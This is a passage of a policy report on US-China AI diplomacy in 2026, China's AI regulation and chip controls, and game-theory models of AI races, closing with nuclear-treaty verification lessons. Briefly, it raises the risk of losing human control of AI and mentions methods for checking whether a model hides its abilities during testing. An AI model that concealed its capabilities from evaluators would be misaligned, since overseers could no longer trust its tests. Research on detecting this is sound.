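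The incident channel is the best-documented result of the talks because both governments announced it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. It also reports that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House's account also includes the incident channel.

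The two sides did not publicly agree on a name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows the risk of treating one government's summary as an agreed text.

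The announcements also leave the difficult details open. Xinhua's list does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name the offices that would exchange warnings. It is unclear, for example, whether criminals using a Chinese model to rob a Korean bank would count as an incident. The list does not require either country to pass warnings on to other countries, so middle powers could be among the last to learn of an incident that affects them unless they build their own network.

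The United States and China agreed on the channel but not on rules for developers. During the visit, Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

#### Shenzhen, November 2026

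On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He still described the incident channel as something the two governments had agreed to establish, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

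Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought at least "minimum guardrails" would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He gave his speech against robust regulation the same day. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should improve communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails, so it is compatible with Trump's but does not confirm an agreement.

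The evidence for the military understanding also comes from an American account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both a broader version from him, in which humans would always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and a narrower one, in which neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither version.

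The difference matters because armies could use AI for many decisions below the level of a major operation, such as choosing targets for a single drone. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who approves a hundred targets in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The nuclear statement of 2024 is firmer because both leaders affirmed it and it concerns a single, recognisable decision.

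### China's position

#### Growth plans and domestic rules

China's government is at least as eager as the US government to spread AI through its economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Like the United States, China hopes AI will make factories, offices and public services more productive. But it sees less conflict between growth and regulation, and it regulated generative AI early.

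Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data, privacy and content. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules burden Chinese companies, but many of them protect the Communist Party's control of information. For instance, chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", a requirement unrelated to preventing a pandemic.

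Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. When they call for AI safety, they may mean reliable software, protection from hackers, political stability or all of these. A framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 also covers more extreme risks, such as the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to make weapons.

The 2023 rules do not apply to research or to models that a company keeps from the public, so they have much the same gap as the Council of Europe's convention. They also did not stop attackers from using DeepSeek's open-weight models in autumn 2026.

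#### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China offers developing countries technology as well as a say in the rules. Nobody can switch off its open-weight models once users have downloaded them, which became a stronger selling point after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A country still needs chips, electricity and engineers to run a downloaded model well, and it may depend on China for the next version.

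In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and suggested Shanghai as its base. Twenty-nine states, including China and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China's 28 partners came mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

The plans China published in 2025 gave the organisation three tasks: promoting joint work on technology, helping poorer countries build skills and infrastructure, and coordinating national rules and technical standards. They included a promise to respect differences between national policies, but no proposals for inspections of developers, a power to approve models or penalties for members. Under this design, members would accept a general duty to cooperate and remain free to regulate as they liked.

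Most of the signatories do not train frontier models, so the organisation's effect on frontier safety would depend mainly on the rules China applied to its own developers. The organisation could have more influence over how AI is used. If many governments adopted the same standards for documents or testing, companies that already met those standards could sell there more easily. Chinese companies would probably be among the first to meet them.

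#### Concern, influence or both

Chinese diplomacy may reflect real worry about AI, since the Communist Party has an obvious reason to fear any system that nobody can control. China's leaders have called for human control of the technology since at least October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, so the demand is not just a response to Mythos. China has endorsed most of the international declarations on AI and voted for the UN's scientific panel. It also regulates its own companies, which a government interested only in winning the AI race might have avoided.

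Others see China's calls for caution as a bid for influence. China gives up little by making them when the United States has several times as much compute and a president who opposes guardrails, and they make China look responsible to countries that resent American dominance. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators treated the September summit partly as a sign of American weakness, claiming that Washington had sought the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a milder Chinese view, that the May meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

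The evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. A government can fear terrorists with AI-made weapons and also want other countries to buy its technology. In 2024, for example, China sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution served China's diplomacy, but it also offered something those countries wanted, and the United States supported it.

Actions that require Beijing to give something up would be better evidence of its motives than speeches are. If China required its companies to test open-weight models for hacking ability and delay unsafe releases, it would lose some of the influence it gains from free models, so the requirement would be strong evidence that it is concerned about safety. A refusal would be weaker evidence that it is unconcerned, because the United States does not restrict open-weight models either and its 2025 AI Action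 Plan encouraged them.

### Chip controls and access to models

The United States limits the AI chips that China can buy, and China sees these limits as an attempt to hold back its development. The main dispute in 2026 has been over Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy under licence.

Asia Times (2026) reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by the time of the Beijing summit, but that none had received any. Stan found that the chips were still not reaching buyers in September. In November, Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which was trying to build its own chips. His explanation is plausible because Beijing has favoured domestic suppliers, but it also suits Washington. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further restrictions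 on China's access to advanced chips.

In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group as saying that farm trade was an easier subject for the two sides than AI or chip controls. They could use early results on trade to build trust. So far, the chip dispute has not stopped the talks. The countries announced the incident channel while the H200 sales were stalled, and Trump and Xi met days after the November restrictions.

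The dispute over chip controls limits what the two countries can agree on. A cap on training compute would look to Beijing like another chip control, especially since the United States would keep its larger stock of chips. American officials worry that China would use safety talks to get the controls relaxed. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that holds this view is unlikely to give up its lead in return for a promise.

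Access to models is equally sensitive. By July, Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Access would create a risk of misuse and would also help China protect the networks that American spies want to enter.

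Even a technical exchange is awkward, because an American expert explaining how a test for hacking ability works may have to reveal which attacks a model can carry out. It is probably safest to share a general method, such as how to check whether a model is hiding its abilities, without the results for a particular model.

### Technical exchange or negotiated limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

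They treat the 2024 nuclear statement as a model. Each country kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. Such an exchange can survive disputes over chips because neither side has made a concession it could withdraw. It may also be the only regular contact between the two countries' testing experts, since the international network of AI safety institutes launched without China.

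Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, would seek agreements that probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. McGuire would tighten chip controls but keep them out of the safety talks. The analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control but suggests a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and use by third parties.

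Technical exchanges and agreements solve different problems. Suppose adopting a safeguard would cost a country 6 and give both countries a benefit of 4 each. Neither would adopt it alone, because it would lose 2. If both adopted it, each would receive 8 and gain 2. Now suppose that sharing test methods cut the cost to 3. Each country would then adopt the safeguard whatever the other did, so a technical exchange would be enough. If sharing cut the cost only to 5, they would still need an agreement.

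Parallel action by the United States and China may be enough to improve testing for accidental failures, since developers have their own reasons to want reliable software. It will probably do little to make either country delay a profitable model to protect foreigners, even if their experts become friendly.

MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right, for now, to put technical work before negotiated limits. A demand for limits on open-weight models would threaten the way China spreads its technology, and could end the talks before they produced anything. Experts could begin with the unsolved technical problem of how to keep safeguards in place after users download a model. Negotiated limits would be more realistic once both sides could describe the same danger in the same terms.

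The incident channel, however, needs some negotiation from the start. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments could commit to contacting each other when something urgent happens. The governments would then have to agree on what is urgent, who must call and how the recipient may use the information. A promise not to exploit a reported flaw would limit both countries' intelligence agencies, but it would not slow either country's AI development.

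## Why states that want rules may still fail to agree

Two governments can both prefer an agreement to a race and still end up racing, because each has to act without knowing what the other will do and each may gain by breaking a promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, uses a number called a payoff to represent how good each combination of choices would be for each side. The payoffs determine whether an agreement would last.

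### Three strategic situations

#### The prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AI at a careful pace or races and neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives the larger prize. If either races, the resulting AI is more dangerous to both.

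Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of coming first, but a country that races alone has a 75% chance. Racing also creates a 5% risk of a disaster in which each country would lose 20, an expected loss of 1. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

| Disaster risk 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
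| A holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and only 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 5 although both could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs.

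#### The assurance game

If both governments come to believe that the risk of disaster is 15%, the expected loss from racing rises from 1 to 3, and nothing else changes.

| Disaster risk 15% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A now does better by holding back if B does, but still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Both mutual restraint and a mutual race are stable. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the perceived risk passes 10%.

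A also needs some confidence that B will hold back. If A thinks B will do so with probability *q*, it expects a payoff of 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from holding back and 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) from racing. The two are equal when *q* is 2/3, so A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

Racing improves A's expected prize by 2 whatever B does, but it adds to the danger only if B holds back, since B's racing would create the same danger anyway. A should therefore hold back if *q* times the expected loss from disaster is at least 2. At a 20% risk of disaster, the expected loss is 4, so A needs to be only 50% confident that B will hold back. At a 50% risk, A needs to be only 20% confident.

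Greater fear of disaster reduces the trust two countries need to avoid a race, but never to zero. A country that is certain its rival will race will race too, however terrible the disaster would be. The 2025 model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is bleaker, because its competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

#### The standards dispute

States can disagree about which rule to adopt even when none of them would be tempted to cheat. Suppose two countries want a common format for reporting AI incidents, and each has already designed one. Both would prefer sharing either format to having no common format, but each would save money if the other switched.

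| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once they have settled on one, neither wants to leave.

The difficulty is in agreeing on a format. Country A will insist on its own if it thinks Country B is more than 40% likely to give in. If both put the chance of the other giving in at 50%, both insist and both get nothing. This could happen with technical standards for AI, since the United States has started its own initiative on AI agents and China wants its new organisation to coordinate standards. But countries can settle such disputes relatively easily, for example by using one country's format for incidents and the other's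 for test results.

### Which situation fits AI

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that AI competition is not a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who takes the loss of control over AI seriously, though opponents of a pause often assume it is. Its model covers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and treats restraint as not building it at all. In the model, if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk of losing control passes 10%.

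In this model, the worse it would be to lose to a rival, the more confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. The turning point stays the same. At a 20% risk, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the figure is 62%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who favour racing and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race towards it also increases the danger of war between the great powers and of losing control of the technology. The paper calls this a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating risks, including misuse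 and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

These arguments depend on both governments believing that the risk of disaster is high enough, because one complacent government can start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. Suppose country A puts the risk at 5% and country B puts it at 15%. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, because it expects 3 from racing and 1 from holding back.

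Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national testing institutes. However, most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024. Since then, the US government has rejected global AI governance but has also agreed to talks with China on AI risks, so it is unclear whether the US and China both see the risk as high enough for an assurance game.

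### Racing to the Precipice

A country can also choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ* (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

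The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is better than losing by *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of safety that all the teams have chosen. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own victory more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

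*εse*/*μ* = *ε*/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this formula gives a number above 1, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can win only if it cuts its safety below the leader's by more than that advantage. The leader can set its safety level as high as its advantage divided by *e*, because at that level overtaking would be too dangerous to benefit the second team. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.3 if *e* were 1, and 0.6 if *e* were 0.5.

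The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. So does adding teams, except that it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and the differences in capability are very large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

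Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capability, because a team that discovers a close rival has more reason to take risks. This doesn't imply that secrecy about safety would help, since the teams cannot make agreements and so have no promises to check.

Two other assumptions limit how well the model applies to states. The first is that losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster but never worse, which leaves out governments that would prefer a disaster to their rival winning. The second, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster harms everyone equally. That may be true of an engineered pathogen, but not of a faulty system that only its developer uses. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on the competitor that ignores safety, and the number of steps left before the goal also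 matters.

### Unequal competitors

The United States has several times as much compute as China, but the two countries' best models are close in quality. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which a wide lead is safer than a narrow one. It therefore matters a great deal whether compute or current model quality better measures how large the lead is.

Roussel and colleagues allow for disasters worse than total defeat, and find that the leader may want to pause when the follower does not. In one example with moderate technical uncertainty, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, the winner takes everything, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The leader prefers to pause, even if its rival races, once it thinks a disaster would be at least 0.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The follower will pause only if it puts that ratio at about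 1.6 or more, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%.

Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower races, so a treaty that treated both countries identically would fail. A treaty might work better if it reduced the advantage of coming first, for example by promising the follower a share of the benefits, because in the model a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

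Some experimental evidence suggests that followers take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. But these patterns came from exploratory analysis, not from testing predictions made in advance. The game was also short, and its risks fell only on the player who took them, whereas the main argument for common rules concerns risks to others.

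The official positions of the two great powers are the opposite of what this theory would suggest. China, which is behind in compute, calls for more caution than the United States does, although it may do so partly to gain diplomatic influence.

### Private companies

Companies rather than states build most frontier models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men described the preferences of a player in an assurance game, who prefers to cooperate if the others do.

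The commercial incentives of the states' AI companies may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main example, if the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%.

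The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the improvement is only illustrative. The reason for the improvement applies more generally. A company that moves faster has a better chance of leading the market but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less.

In late September 2026, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. In the model, even if every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from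 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

A national law could solve this problem among companies in one country, but a race with foreign companies would still be a problem between states. The two-country tables also leave out companies' lobbying against limits.

### Repeated dealings

The United States and China will deal with each other many times, so each can punish the other later for breaking a promise. This threat can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat is weaker for AI because one side may win before the other can punish it.

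Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a version of their model where AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose the two countries face the prisoner's dilemma with a 5% disaster risk, and each round lasts a year. Until AGI arrives, each earns 1 a year if both hold back and 0.5 a year if both race. A country that cheats by racing while the other holds back earns 1.5 that year, and both race from then on.

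If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a country does better by keeping the agreement, which is worth 10, than by breaking it, which is worth 8.2. At 80%, breaking it is worth more, about 6.9 compared with 6.3. With these numbers, the agreement holds only while the yearly chance is below 50%. Restraint would therefore be easiest to arrange early and might collapse when AGI seemed close.

#### Detection and trust

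Punishment also requires each side to notice cheating. *Racing to Ruin* describes two competitors who raise the risk of a shared disaster for as long as either continues. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at some point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, because a competitor that stopped alone would fall behind before its rival responded.

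Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each competitor suspects the other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, they race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may either race or stop immediately, and faster detection can make things worse because each side is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, making it faster helps again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competitors that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Among the equilibria it studies, racing is the only one when the danger is low, and careful pacing is possible only when the danger is higher. Pacing is also harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead. Developers keep advanced models for internal use, so the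 public performance of American and Chinese models is a poor guide to whether either country is holding back. Inspections might provide better evidence.

#### Agreements that expire

Even a pause that begins well may not last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

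Suppose both states pause but keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that secretly restarted would need less than six months to catch up. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need more costly monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its cost for about 19 months. That period would rise to almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, but they give a good reason to limit compute growth during a pause or to set a date for renegotiation.

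### Barrett and self-enforcing agreements

When many states negotiate an agreement, each may also prefer to stay outside it and enjoy the benefits without following the rules. No world authority can force a state to join, so the agreement must be self-enforcing, which means that each member does better by keeping it than by leaving or breaking it.

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for pollution in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve on separate national action when many countries share the resource. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), this and another early study found that typically only two or three countries would join without extra incentives.

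Suppose, as a simplified example, that each of 100 identical states can adopt a safeguard that costs it 2.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. Members of an agreement choose together what is best for the group. Two members would not adopt the safeguard, because each would receive a benefit of 2 at a cost of 2.5. Three members would adopt it, because each would then receive 3, a net gain of 0.5.

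None of the three member states wants to leave, because the other two would then give up and everyone would get nothing. But a fourth state gets 3 by staying outside and only 1.5 by joining, so the agreement stops at three members and achieves 3% of the possible gain.

If the safeguard costs 95.5, the stable agreement has 96 members, because any smaller group would lose money. This agreement achieves 96% of the possible gain, but that gain is small. Even universal adoption would leave each state only 4.5 better off, compared with 97.5 in the low-cost case. Barrett's theory has the same pattern, in which an agreement attracts many members only when cooperation would add little.

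#### The assumptions behind small coalitions

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) sets out the usual assumptions of these models. States decide once whether to join a single agreement that is open to everyone. Members keep their promises, and outsiders benefit without having to contribute. When a member leaves, the others do whatever is then best for them, so they punish it only if doing so benefits them.

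This result depends on these assumptions. Even an agreement among all states can be stable if one departure would make it collapse, but the remaining members may not want to end the agreement when a state leaves. Grabisch and colleagues find that a cost for leaving can also make stable agreements larger.

Differences between states can make agreement easier or harder. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, notes that unequal costs and benefits can allow larger agreements. But a state that pays a lot and benefits little needs compensation. Finus describes a climate model with 12 regions in which no agreement is stable under the usual assumptions. When members share the gains in proportion to their emissions, a group that includes the United States and China becomes stable and achieves about 36% of the possible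 gain.

#### Small coalitions in AI

A small coalition is less of a problem for frontier AI than for pollution. The United States and China have most of the world's compute, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. They would also receive much of the benefit, because a disaster could harm both.

Barrett's result is more worrying for middle powers. If a group of them pays for careful testing and persuades developers to fix dangerous models, other countries get the same protection for free. Members could partly solve this problem by keeping some benefits for themselves, such as detailed test results or access to one another's markets. Finus notes that exclusive benefits may make agreements such as NATO more stable.

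The long list of signatories to the Delhi Declaration is also less impressive given that the text was voluntary and required them to give up almost nothing. Governments had little reason to stay out, and a demanding rule would probably attract fewer signatories.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics object that describing AI as a race encourages countries to behave as if they were in one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the case for racing usually includes the assumption that someone else is already racing or soon will be. Officials who accept this assumption too readily may provoke other countries to race.

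The assurance game shows how states that want rules could still fail to agree. At a 15% risk of disaster, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 75%, then hears the rival's leaders promise to win the AI race and lowers its estimate to 50%. It should now race, although the technology and the danger have not changed. The rival will see this and have more reason to race as well.

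Kratsios used this kind of language in New Delhi when he described American policy as a strategy for winning the AI race. Private companies' plans can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that argued against a pause. The article pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The plan was stronger evidence that one company was racing than that the Chinese government would refuse a mutual limit.

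The objection has less force if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would race whatever they called it. Talk of a race may also be accurate. The United States restricts chip exports to slow China down, and both governments want their companies to advance quickly. Avoiding the word would not reassure a rival that could see the data centres. But leaders could be more careful about presenting the race as inevitable. A public offer to slow down if the other side provably did the same would commit a government to little and give its rival a reason to think cooperation more likely.

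## What nuclear, chemical and biological agreements show

In the game-theory models, rivals keep an agreement only if they can detect cheating in time and the cheater loses something by it. Governments have tried to meet both conditions in treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Only the biological weapons treaty lacks inspectors, so comparing the three treaties' records gives some evidence of how much inspection achieves.

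*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. But even the nuclear lessons are uncertain, because nobody can test how many countries would have built a bomb during the Cold War without the nuclear treaty.

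### What makes a precedent informative

A weapons treaty is a better guide to AI if its members faced similar conditions. Five are especially important:

- incentives: whether the states that gave something up also feared what others might do with it
- detectability: whether outsiders can notice a violation before it does harm
- number of actors: how many states or companies could break the rules
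- civilian value: how much peaceful activity the rules could disrupt
- private ownership: whether companies hold the technology and its secrets

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Both superpowers feared more nuclear states | Military value seemed doubtful | Old stockpiles had limited military value | Both great powers want the lead but fear some misuse |
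| Detectability | Large plants, radioactive material | Small laboratories, living agents that multiply | Visible stockpiles, easily hidden small batches | Large data centres, easily copied models |
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Many | Few developers, many users |
| Civilian value | Moderate | High | High | Very high |
| Private ownership | Limited | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |

Each of the three weapons resembles frontier AI in only some respects. Training a frontier model is like making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, because both require large, expensive facilities and few organisations can do either. A finished model is more like a germ, which anyone with a sample can multiply. Chemical weapons agreements are the most useful comparison on private ownership, because they required companies to let foreign inspectors into working factories.

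### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that this access depends on compliance with the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards.

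In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Hatz cites the argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but they have not agreed that either should limit its own models.

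### How inspectors count nuclear material

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. The operator records everything that enters or leaves a plant and regularly measures what is there. The inspectors verify these figures and calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. This could be theft or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

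In a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed one significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect a diversion within about a month, before the state could finish a bomb.

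All this works because nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. If it leaves one place, it must be somewhere else.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. They had visited one of its sites, Tuwaitha, for years, but their routine inspections did not cover the buildings where some of the work took place. The accounts for the declared material had shown little sign of the programme.

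The IAEA could already request a special inspection if it thought its information was insufficient, but had rarely done so. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors a broader picture of a country's nuclear industry. States that accept the protocol must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium.

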